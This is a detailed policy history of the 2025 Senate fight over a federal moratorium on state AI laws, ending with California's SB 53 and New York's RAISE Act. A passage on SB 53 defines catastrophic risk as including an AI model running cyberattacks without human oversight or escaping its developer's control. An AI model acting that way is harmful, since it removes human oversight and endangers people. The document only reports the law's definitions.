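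They also appealed to common sense. Common law consists of general rules, such as the duty not to injure people through carelessness, and is unlikely to burden AI more than anything else, so a condition that applied only to common law would have had almost no effect. A statute written in response to AI could easily burden AI disproportionately, so the drafters more likely had statutes in mind.

If the condition covers the whole list, a law aimed at AI may fail it. Arnold and Bullock argued that the ELVIS Act's burden on AI was likely disproportionate because the act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot statute, which places no burden on companies that don't offer a chatbot.

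This step depends on what the burden has to be proportionate to. If the comparison is with other technologies, any law written only for AI fails almost automatically. If it is with the harm the law prevents, a requirement that imposes little burden and could save a child's life would pass. The draft's reference to a law's "underlying purposes" somewhat supports the second meaning. However, "undue" already covers burdens that are excessive for their purpose, and courts try to give each word in a statute its own meaning. That favors reading "disproportionate" as a comparison with other technologies, as Arnold and Bullock do.

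A vague condition does more damage if companies can sue under it. Some commentators assumed that only the Commerce Department could enforce the pause, by withdrawing a state's money. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, an earlier commentary with the same main title, thought this was probably wrong. The central sentence provided that no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws. It did not mention the department, and nothing else in the draft or the BEAD statute made the loss of funds the only penalty. The Airline Deregulation Act has similar wording, and courts have let private companies sue under it to stop states from enforcing preempted laws. In the leading case, *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), airlines sued to stop Texas's attorney general from applying consumer protection law to their fare advertisements.

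*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) describes two ways a company could have used the pause in court. If it expected a state to sue, it could ask a federal court for a declaratory judgment, which settles the parties' rights in advance. If the state had already sued, the company could raise the pause as a defense. Arnold and Bullock thought that letting companies use the pause this way might break the Byrd rule, because giving outsiders a right to sue is not a necessary term of a federal grant. They suggested stating that the only penalty a state could face was losing the new money, but the compromise did not include such a statement.

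States could have pointed out that the agency that pays a grant normally enforces its conditions, and that courts are often reluctant to let outsiders sue over them. But a company facing an expensive new state law would have lost little by suing.

### The R Street Institute's defense

Supporters of the pause read the same words very differently. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argued that the draft only clarified an exemption that already covered all generally applicable laws, by naming a few kinds of them. In this reading, civil rights laws, the power to order product recalls, and common-law remedies were already exempt.

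R Street acknowledged that critics thought the burden condition could undermine these exemptions, but did not read it that way. It expected states to stretch the exemption instead, by regulating AI through laws that weren't labeled as AI regulation. It also defended the general wording, arguing that once Congress starts writing very specific exemptions, other interests ask for their own and the negotiations may never finish.

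The prediction about states is plausible. A legislature that wanted rules for chatbots could have written a law on all interactive services that minors use and waited to see whether anyone challenged it. But R Street did not explain what the condition would do if it did not limit the exemption, or answer the point about the comma.

R Street's main claim, that the compromise only clarified an existing exemption, also implies that a law too focused on AI to qualify before 29 June still did not qualify afterward. Blackburn wanted to protect laws such as the ELVIS Act, and on R Street's account the list gave those laws no new protection. She had not needed Cruz's help to protect ordinary consumer law. Arnold and Bullock thought the draft was worse, because it put even general laws on data protection or facial recognition at risk. R Street had the better case on most general laws, while Arnold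 and Bullock had the better case on laws written for AI.

### Three laws under the clause

A state attorney general might use the state's general ban on deceptive practices to sue a chatbot company that advertised its product as safe for children while knowing it was not. Before the compromise, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had warned that the moratorium could block even basic consumer and anti-fraud laws when an AI system was involved. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute replied that such laws would still apply to AI companies (Reason, 2025). The compromise strengthened Rinehart's position by naming deceptive-practices laws in its exemption.

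The suit would probably survive on any reading. If the burden condition applies only to common law, the attorney general doesn't have to meet it. If it applies to the whole list, a ban on false advertising burdens a chatbot company no more than it burdens a toy manufacturer. The company could still argue that the burden was "undue" if the state asked a judge to order a costly redesign of the chatbot, and not just honest advertising and a fine.

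The ELVIS Act, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), is a harder case. It amended a 1984 law on the commercial use of people's identities. It gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, and it defines voice to include a simulation. People can sue over the use of their voice or likeness in advertising without their consent, and they can sue anyone who publishes or performs it knowing that the use was unauthorized. Latham & Watkins notes in *The ELVIS Act* that the act also covers human impersonators.

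Another clause allows suits against anyone who knowingly distributes an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) described this clause as taking "direct aim at AI platforms".

If the burden condition applies only to common law, Tennessee's whole act probably survives, because the list names voice and likeness. If it applies to the whole list, the rules on advertising and publication should still survive, since an advertiser who hires an impersonator is as liable as one who uses software. But the clause on tools would be at serious risk, because nearly every product that fits its description is an AI program for cloning voices or faces. Tennessee's best argument would be that the clause belongs to a general statute on rights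 of publicity, and the draft protected requirements imposed "under" such a law.

Arnold and Bullock treated the act as a single thing. They were probably right about where most of its practical effects would fall, but the text is more general than they suggested. Even so, Tennessee could have lost the part that covers the companies making the software, leaving singers to use the rest of the act against individual users.

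State bills on minors and companion chatbots had the weakest claim to the exemption. Cantwell's analysis of the draft, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, describes several. A Minnesota bill would have barred companion chatbot platforms from letting minors use them for "recreational purposes". A New York bill would have required chatbot companies to give a suicide hotline number to users who mentioned self-harm. A North Carolina bill would have imposed on platforms a "duty of loyalty" to their users.

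The Minnesota bill clearly pertains to child online safety, but it regulates only chatbots. To save it, the state would have had to persuade a court both that every child online safety law counts as generally applicable and that the burden condition applies only to common law. On Arnold and Bullock's reading, the bill fails because AI companies bear the entire burden. It would have been hard to defend even if the court weighed the burden against the bill's purpose, since barring all minors from using a service for recreation is about the heaviest restriction a state could choose.

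The New York bill would have done better on that last test, because showing a hotline number costs a company almost nothing and might prevent a suicide. But the bill would still have failed if a court compared the burden on AI with the burden on other technologies. On the most natural reading of the draft, a state that took the money probably could not have enforced either bill. A frontier-safety law would have had even less protection, because it regulates only AI and fits none of the listed subjects.

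A legislature could have rewritten the New York bill to cover every online service that holds conversations with users, including those staffed by people. This would have given the bill a much better chance of surviving, and R Street predicted roughly this. Minnesota's ban would have been harder to rewrite, because extending it to all interactive services would have kept minors out of ordinary games and message boards.

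### Objections from child-safety groups

On 30 June, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) wrote to the Senate's leaders asking them to strike the provision entirely. Common Sense Media, Encode and Young People's Alliance again headed the list of signatories, now with Americans for Responsible Innovation. ParentsSOS and ParentsTogether Action signed again, along with Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy. Other signatories included the Alexander Neville Foundation, the Becca Schmill Foundation, the Devin J Norring Foundation and the family of Carson Bride, all named for children who had died. Groups that work against sexual abuse also signed, including Thorn, the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Rape, Abuse, and Incest National Network.

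Like Arnold and Bullock, the groups mainly argued that many of the state laws were recent responses to algorithms and AI, so they "burden AI systems by design" and would fall outside the exemption. The groups expected technology companies to challenge nearly every such law and were certain that the ELVIS Act would have a disproportionate effect on AI. For the reasons given above, this last claim was stronger than the act's text justifies.

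The groups also expected states with established AI laws and healthy budgets to refuse the money, which would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. But that weakens their warning that "countless laws across the country" would end up in court, because laws in states that refused would have been safe. The danger was greatest in poorer states, where children would have had less protection than children in California or New York.

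The shorter term did not reassure the groups, because temporary federal moratoria can become permanent. They gave no example, but the ban on state taxes on internet access is a well-known one. Congress imposed it for three years in 1998, renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

Common Sense Media complained separately that the senators had written the new language without its input and released it late at night, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The complaint mattered because Blackburn had presented the deal as a protection for children. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) called the exemptions "meaningless" because of the burden condition, and EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, also doubted that states could enforce the laws Blackburn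 wanted to save. Axios (2025) reported that the pushback centered on the condition, and Blackburn herself soon disowned the language.

### Cantwell's objections and the pending lawsuits

Cantwell said the compromise did nothing to protect children and called it "Section 230 on steroids", after the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. She and Edward Markey of Massachusetts filed an amendment to remove the provision.

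She also repeated her warning that Lutnick could force the pause on states by holding up their broadband plans. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that she was "still wrong". The draft did not rule out such pressure, and revised state plans were due on 4 September.

Parts of her list of threatened laws were less convincing. She included old state robocall laws, such as one Arkansas passed in 1981, on the theory that an automatic dialing machine is a form of AI. But a machine that dials through a list of numbers makes no predictions and uses no statistical model, so it fits the draft's definitions poorly. Newer dialers that predict when someone will answer would fit better. Her warning about laws on addictive feeds was much stronger, because a state can hardly restrict a recommendation algorithm without burdening an automated decision system.

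Her most serious claim was that the draft would affect thousands of pending lawsuits and give Meta and TikTok a "get out of jail free card". She cited a suit by dozens of state attorneys general accusing Meta of designing its platforms to addict teenagers. She also cited families' suits against TikTok over children who died attempting viral challenges, and suits over an eating disorder and a suicide that the families linked to Snapchat.

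The attorneys general had the most reason to worry. They enforce state law on behalf of the state, which the pause prohibited, and a social media feed probably counts as an automated decision system. But a claim that Meta misled the public about its products should have survived, like the suit over chatbot advertising, because it depends on the general deceptive-practices laws that the draft named. Claims against the design of a feed were at greater risk, because a state that won could force the company to change its algorithm, which the company would call an undue burden. School districts, which are usually local government bodies, might have faced the same problem as the attorneys general.

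Parents' lawsuits were better protected from the pause. It barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation", and a parent suing a company is not a state. Many families also rely on negligence and product liability, which are largely common law. The Supreme Court considered similar wording in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), in which a man whose wife had died in a boating accident sued the manufacturer of the outboard motor for failing to install a propeller guard. Justice Stevens wrote for a unanimous Court that federal boat-safety law did not block the suit, because "law" and "regulation", used together, covered only rules that a legislature or agency had enacted. The Texas Supreme Court quoted that reasoning as recently as 2024, according to Syfert's *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*.

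The compromise made this defense less secure than it could have been. It listed "a body of common law" among the laws that were exempt if they met the burden condition, and a law doesn't need an exemption from a ban that doesn't cover it. A company could therefore have argued that the pause covered common law and that a jury's verdict against its algorithm would be an undue burden. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, called the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original in this respect, because earlier drafts had exempted common law without a burden condition. Its statement was reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

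Cantwell also said that parents and states would have to prove that a law did not unduly burden the company, and the coalition of 130 groups said the same of states. The draft does not assign the burden of proof. A company that raises preemption as a defense normally has to prove it, although a court might have required a state that relied on an exemption to show that its law qualified. Cantwell's version of the clause also left out its commas, including the one that best supports her view that the condition applied to every law on the list.

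She was right that the suits were at risk, if the risk was delay. In any state that took its share of the $500 million, companies would have gained a new argument to raise before trial and again on appeal, and some claims about the design of feeds might have failed. But most suits rested on general law, parents had good reasons to think the pause did not apply to their suits, and a state could have avoided the problem by refusing the money.

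## 30 June and 1 July 2025: the collapse of the deal and the 99–1 vote

On the morning of Monday, 30 June, the moratorium seemed likely to pass. Blackburn, its loudest Republican critic, had agreed to the five-year version. She also had a reason beyond state law to want the deal to hold, because Cruz chaired the Senate committee that would have to take up her bill, KOSA. Shakeel Hashim's article *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, in his AI newsletter Transformer, cites a Politico report that Blackburn agreed to the compromise partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance the bill. This fits what she had said about KOSA on Sunday.

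### Monday's campaign against the deal

The Institute for Law and AI published its criticism of the draft late on Sunday. On Monday several advocacy groups passed it to the Senate's leaders, according to Transformer. The letter from over 130 organizations, which also objected to the condition about burdens on AI, went to the leaders the same day.

A separate campaign began at eight that morning. *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, by The Verge's Nguyen, describes how Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs an advocacy group, the Article III Project, phoned Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and asked for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. Bannon disliked the moratorium but had assumed that if Blackburn could accept the compromise, his audience could too. Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original and that they had to kill it.

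Davis used his hour on the air to call the pause an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies and urge viewers to call their senators. He says 3,000 people contacted Senate offices 9,000 times over the next day and night. If those contacts were spread evenly over the 53 Republican offices, each received about 170. Staff would have noticed, but the volume alone does not explain why a senator would change sides.

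The two men also worked in private. Bannon phoned Blackburn soon after Davis went off the air, promised her his audience's support and told her she did not have to compromise. Davis concentrated on the White House. Trump had said nothing in public about the deal, and his endorsement would probably have kept many Republicans behind it. Davis told the AP that he texted the president and advised him to stay neutral, while Cruz, Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, pressed for his support (AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)). On Monday night a rumor spread that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m., but none came.

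By about 2 p.m. lobbyists for technology companies were hearing that Blackburn might offer an amendment to strike the provision. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his show that she had turned against the deal. A Republican aide told reporters that she had not, but two hours later Blackburn confirmed that she had.

### Blackburn's withdrawal

In a statement published by Axios, Blackburn thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She said it could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own preemptive laws, such as KOSA and an online privacy law.

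Better wording could have met Blackburn's complaint about the language. An analysis for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the letter from the 130 organizations alerted her to the condition about burdens, and that she walked away when Cruz would not remove it. But she also demanded that Congress pass KOSA before any moratorium, which ruled out even the one she had accepted on Sunday. She was returning to the position she had taken at the hearing in May. When Axios asked whether the two senators were still negotiating, her spokesperson replied that she now supported striking the whole provision.

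Her wording had also changed. On Sunday she had spoken of protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", and on Monday she replaced the last group with conservatives. Davis cited the same three groups, telling Nguyen he had warned the administration that AI companies wanted to steal copyrights, harm children for profit and "cancel conservatives". The similarity suggests that the populist campaign had some influence on her, or at least on how she explained herself. Her office later disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to leave the deal.

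At about 9 p.m. Blackburn filed amendment 2814, with Cantwell as her cosponsor. Its operative text was one line, "Strike section 40012." Cantwell and Markey had already filed an amendment to do the same thing, but other Republicans could more easily support one led by Blackburn. Susan Collins of Maine soon joined them, and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) lists her as a sponsor. Cruz told a reporter "the night is young" and did not yet concede.

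### Whether Blackburn had first supported the moratorium

Some coverage presented Blackburn as a supporter who changed her mind. Radio Ink's *US Senate Rejects AI State Law Freeze, Rules Remain For Radio* called her amendment a "significant shift". Other outlets listed her among Republicans who had opposed the provision from the start, and her own statements mostly support that description.

She spoke against the House version at the May hearing on deepfakes. On 18 June she appeared beside Cantwell at an online briefing and said "we do not need a moratorium" that would stop states from protecting their citizens, according to a Senate Commerce Committee transcript. A week later she, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul wrote to Majority Leader Thune, according to PYMNTS's *Opposition To Proposed 10-year Ban On State AI Regs Growing More Intense* (2025).

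At the same time, she was offering Cruz terms. Her proposal, seen by Axios (2025), would have cut the pause to two years and exempted existing state AI laws, rules on civil torts (wrongs for which people can sue), and laws on children's online safety. Her spokesperson said she "remains opposed to the provision". In Sunday's deal, she accepted five years and gave up the general exemption for existing laws, which would have protected Tennessee's ELVIS Act regardless of whether the act placed too great a burden on AI. Her later objections to the draft therefore came partly from these concessions.

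Blackburn never supported the ten-year ban. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, she supported a shorter ban, with exemptions, for less than a day. She did not oppose preemption in general. Her statement on Monday called for Congress to pass "federally preemptive legislation" before stopping the states from acting.

### Counting the votes

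The 47 Democrats needed four Republican votes to strike the moratorium, because an amendment fails on a tie. Three amendments to the budget bill failed 50–50 during the session. Almost all of Cantwell's caucus appeared to support her.

Four Republicans had publicly opposed the provision before the deal:

- Blackburn wanted to protect the ELVIS Act and state laws on children's online safety.
- Hawley, of Missouri, defended individual rights. In May he asked why Congress would stop states from helping people protect their personal data or artists protect their work, according to NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*.
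- Paul, of Kentucky, objected on grounds of federalism. "I'm not much on the federal government telling the states what to do," he said in Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025).
- Ron Johnson, of Wisconsin, appears among the most ardent opponents in The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025), which does not give his reasons.

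These four and a united Democratic caucus had exactly 51 votes. When Blackburn joined Cruz on Sunday, the opponents fell to 50, one short of a majority. They regained it when she rejoined them on Monday.

Nguyen, by contrast, adds only Hawley and Paul to the Democrats before Blackburn's return, which in her account produced a 50–50 deadlock. Collins then provided the majority. If Johnson still opposed the provision, Collins was the 52nd vote. Either way, Cruz had probably lost by late Monday evening.

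It is harder to say whether Cruz would have won if Blackburn had stayed with him. The opponents could have won without her if Johnson and Collins had both voted to strike the compromise. But Collins joined them only after Blackburn broke with Cruz, and her support surprised people following the count. Some other Republicans were also waiting to see what happened. John Cornyn of Texas was concerned about how the moratorium would affect his state's new AI law. Lindsey Graham had wanted Cruz and Blackburn to settle their dispute, and he had no settlement to support once she withdrew.

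By then, Republican leaders had little reason to fight for the moratorium. They could lose only three of their own senators on the budget bill and wanted to pass it before 4 July. In the closely divided House, Marjorie Taylor Greene was threatening to vote against the final bill if the moratorium was still in it.

### The vote

Early on Tuesday, Thune arranged for the Senate to take up the compromise first and the motion to strike next. Cruz rose at 4:04 a.m., according to the log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). The Congressional Record (2025) shows that he called up the compromise, said that Trump had praised it in a conversation the night before, and complained that the other side had backed out a couple of hours earlier. He said, "Our deal would have passed easily," and then withdrew the compromise.

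He may have been right about the first of the two votes, but the motion to strike was the main danger to him. The compromise would have cut the pause from ten years to five, so even a senator who wanted no pause could have voted for it as an improvement.

Cruz blamed "outside interests", naming China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the mayor of Los Angeles, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and left-wing groups. He left out Bannon and Davis, the 17 Republican governors, and the conservative family groups. Blackburn, speaking next, said she regretted that they had not found a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and the House members who had raised concerns.

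She argued that the section should be struck because Congress had shown it could not legislate on new technology. It had not passed an online privacy law, the NO FAKES Act, or the COPIED Act, which dealt with tracing the origin of AI-generated content. She said the states had acted and were "protecting children in the virtual space" as well as entertainers, broadcasters, podcasters and authors.

Cruz had suggested a voice vote, in which senators call out their answers and the clerk records no names. He said many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The vote opened at 4:09 a.m., and at 4:24 the presiding officer announced 99 in favor and one against.

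The 99–1 vote is a poor measure of opposition to the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own provision even though he still believed in it, and most of his Republican colleagues had not changed their views either. When NOTUS asked Republican senators about the House version in May, most were receptive to its goals. Mike Rounds of South Dakota said he supported the concept because differing state rules would slow American developers. According to IAPP, Todd Young of Indiana wanted a shorter pause, until the end of Trump's term, to force Congress to write national rules.

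Senators like these could no longer vote for the compromise because Cruz had withdrawn it, so a vote against Blackburn's amendment was a vote to keep the ten-year version. That version was going to lose, and a Republican who supported it would have gone on record against governors and attorneys general of the same party, and against groups campaigning for children, for no practical gain. The tally before the collapse, with four Republicans openly opposed and a few more uneasy, is a better guide to what the Senate thought than the 99–1 vote. It suggests the chamber was split almost evenly.

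Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment. He had just announced his retirement, so he had less to fear from voters or from Trump. The press gallery's log casts doubt on a later explanation that he was voting against every amendment on principle. At 1:53 a.m. every Republican, including Tillis, had voted to waive the budget rules for John Kennedy of Louisiana's amendment on teachers. Tillis may have made an exception for that amendment, or he may have wanted to keep the moratorium.

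The Senate passed the whole bill shortly after noon by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie and Collins, Paul and Tillis voting no. The House accepted the Senate's version two days later, and Trump signed it on 4 July without any moratorium.

### Why the moratorium lost

The main accounts of the defeat differ partly because they explain different things. Nguyen focuses on who turned Blackburn and the rest of the party against the moratorium on Monday, and reports that Republican staff and conservative lobbyists credited Bannon and Davis entirely. AP covers the preceding weeks and emphasizes states' rights and, above all, conservatives' distrust of large technology companies. IAPP focuses on Blackburn, groups her with "kids-first purists", and attributes her reversal to the letter about child-safety laws. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes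 a broad coalition and gives more weight to the broadband money.

Nguyen's version relies heavily on Bannon's and Davis's own accounts of their role. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, who had also lobbied against the moratorium, told her that events had gone basically as the two men described, and he had no obvious reason to give them the credit. But the legal criticism, the coalition's letter and the calls from Bannon's audience all reached the Senate within about a day, so the timing does not show which of them persuaded Blackburn. Trump's silence was what Davis had asked for, but the president may simply not have wanted to take sides in his own party.

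The broadband money mattered most before the last day. Because the moratorium was linked to BEAD grants, opponents could warn rural states, where the grants were popular, that they might lose them. Axios reported that some Republicans objected to putting the grants at risk and to losing state laws they valued. But the 27 June draft had removed most of the risk for states that refused the new money, and the moratorium still seemed to have the votes on 30 June.

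Federalism was probably the objection that most Republicans shared. Paul gave it as his reason, and the attorneys general and governors had centered their letters on it. But supporters of the pause still expected to win on Monday, after all those letters had arrived. The governors' opposition made it easy for the remaining Republicans to abandon the provision once it was losing.

Federalism is hard to separate from child safety in practice. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called the provision federal overreach and gave the example that Texas could not enforce new protections for children against AI-generated pornography. She later told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that she had first thought the moratorium would undo a law she and her colleagues had just passed to protect children. Their legislature meets only every other year, so they could not have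 responded until 2027. A defense of state power needs an example of what states would do with it, and few people in either party would dispute protecting children.

Adam Thierer, who had first proposed a moratorium, told AP that "animus" toward technology companies was the "differentiating factor" among Republicans. Many conservatives believed that social media companies had suppressed their speech during the pandemic and around elections. This distrust explains why Bannon's audience responded so quickly, and why Republicans who wanted to beat China at AI could still reject a measure presented as necessary for that. It does not explain why Blackburn, who had criticized the same companies for years, was willing to make a deal on Sunday.

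Blackburn's decision had more to do with particular state laws. Axios identifies her main motives as support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long effort to pass children's online safety laws. In her own statements, Tennessee's AI laws were at least as prominent as children's safety. At the June briefing she spoke at length about the ELVIS Act and the state's singers and songwriters. Two of the three unfinished measures she listed on the Senate floor deal with copying people's work or likeness, and KOSA was not on the list. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, an article on her website after the vote, again gives the ELVIS Act as its first example of a state law. Her office's press release, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), does mention KOSA, and it names creators and "precious children" together.

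Blackburn's withdrawal from the deal also hurt KOSA. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist on AI, told Axios that it had stopped whatever momentum the bill had left and damaged trust in both chambers. IAPP thought KOSA and the NO FAKES Act were now much less likely to advance. Blackburn replied that she was still committed to working with Cruz and the House to pass KOSA. But if she had only wanted to help KOSA, she would have done better to stay in the deal. She gave up some of Cruz's goodwill to keep state laws enforceable, which suggests that she either cared a great deal about those laws or feared the reaction if she abandoned them.

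The deal is the best evidence of how much child safety counted. When Cruz agreed to exempt laws protecting children and creators, he won over one senator. Hawley and Paul opposed the moratorium on broader grounds, and neither came out in support. When the exemption turned out to be unreliable, Cruz lost the senator he had gained, and on the most likely count hers was the deciding vote. Child safety was therefore probably decisive, but only together with musicians' rights and only because the Senate was already so evenly divided for other reasons. It had little to do with the last 45 or so votes, which came from Republicans who abandoned the moratorium once it was going to fail anyway.

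### The part played by AI safety groups

Several organizations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI worked against the moratorium, mostly without talking about those risks. Encode had helped lead both large coalition letters, which put children first. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Congress with arguments about states' rights and consumer protection. Its spokesperson, Chris MacKenzie, told The Texas Tribune that new concerns about jobs or online safety would come up over ten years and that states should be able to respond.

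In the last week of June, the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit based in Texas, was preparing advertisements for conservative viewers in Washington, to run on Fox News streaming, Newsmax and the web. They would highlight past warnings by conservative politicians, including Cruz, about AI surpassing human abilities and "going rogue". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which also lobbied on the issue, argued that blocking the states while Congress did nothing amounted to putting innovation above everything else.

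Hashim writes in Transformer that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the campaigning of Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for Law and AI and others. This is plausible, because she had accepted the compromise on the understanding that it protected certain laws, and the institute's lawyers were among the first to explain in detail why it might not. The groups then made sure that Senate leaders saw the explanation. Bannon's audience could pressure Blackburn, but the legal analysis gave her a specific reason to say that the text did not do what she wanted.

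Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter". The events of that weekend do not fully support this claim, because the compromise had no federal replacement either, and on Monday morning both its supporters and its opponents expected it to pass.

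### Would a narrower ban have passed?

Hashim doubted that the result was much of a victory for AI safety. Blackburn had been ready to accept a moratorium that spared laws on children and creators, and many groups on the winning side cared mainly about existing harms. He wrote "I bet it would have passed" if the moratorium had covered only laws like SB 1047, which dealt with extreme risks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and worries mainly about catastrophic risks, interpreted the defeat similarly. He thought the opposition that mattered came from Republicans, especially Trump's populist supporters, and had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, though he presumed that such worries had a large influence in the background. He thought child safety was the wrong focus but agreed with Blackburn that if Congress can't do the job, it shouldn't stop others from doing it. He was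 glad of the result but unhappy with the debate, in which he had heard neither side offer a long-term plan for governing advanced AI.

Mowshowitz also warned against copying the strategy elsewhere. Opponents of a bad bill can point to any of its faults, including ones they care little about, and may need only a few defections to defeat it, but supporters of a good bill have to explain what it is for.

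The compromise of 29 June is the best evidence for Hashim's bet. It exempted, at least on its face, the laws Blackburn cared about and left frontier-safety laws blocked. She accepted it, and nothing in her public statements suggests that this loss troubled her. A ban limited to frontier-safety laws would have met even less opposition from the states, because none had such a law in force in June 2025. Arkansas could have kept its law on sexual images, Utah its disclosure rules and Tennessee the ELVIS Act. Parents' groups would have had little reason to join the campaign.

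Some of the opposition would have remained. Paul disliked federal orders to the states on any subject. Bannon told Nguyen that he objected to "completely unregulated AI driven by four people", including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a ban on frontier-safety laws would have protected those companies. Greene's main argument, that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years, applies more strongly to the most advanced models than to chatbots or feeds.

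If Hawley, Paul and Johnson had all voted with the Democrats to remove a narrow ban, they would have had 50 votes, one short of the number needed. Hashim was therefore probably right, assuming that Collins would not have objected to a ban that left laws on children alone.

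## SB 53 and the RAISE Act, July 2025 to December 2026

By the time the US Senate struck the moratorium on 1 July 2025, New York's legislature had passed a frontier-safety bill, the RAISE Act. It cleared both houses on 12 June, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953*, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed it. California's SB 53 had passed only the state Senate, on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, and was still mainly a whistleblower-protection bill. Axios' *California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban* (2025) warned in early June that the federal ban could hinder the state's broader plans for governing AI models.

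Eight days after the Senate vote, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding his bill, SB 53, into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the new provisions to an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. A California Legislature analysis lists three sponsors, including Encode, which had just helped lead the coalition letters about children and the moratorium. The Assembly adopted the final amendments on 5 September and passed the bill a week later, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

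### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, but it does not stop any company from releasing a model, however dangerous.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the act.

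The act addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

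Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it then takes, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model) and the risks from models used only inside the company. The company chooses the content, but the attorney general can sue if it breaks its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise as little as possible.

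With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If it discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

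SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law has little protection under either statute.

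Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company the law classifies as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. In its analysis, the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach very light-touch.

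### How New York's governor changed the RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It would also have required them to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their safety tests. The attorney general could have sought fines and court orders to stop violations.

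Hochul negotiated these provisions away. She signed the June text on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on a "chapter amendment" that would replace most of it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and that Hochul signed it on 27 March. The legislative tracking firm MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the amended law as mostly California's text with several New York provisions kept.

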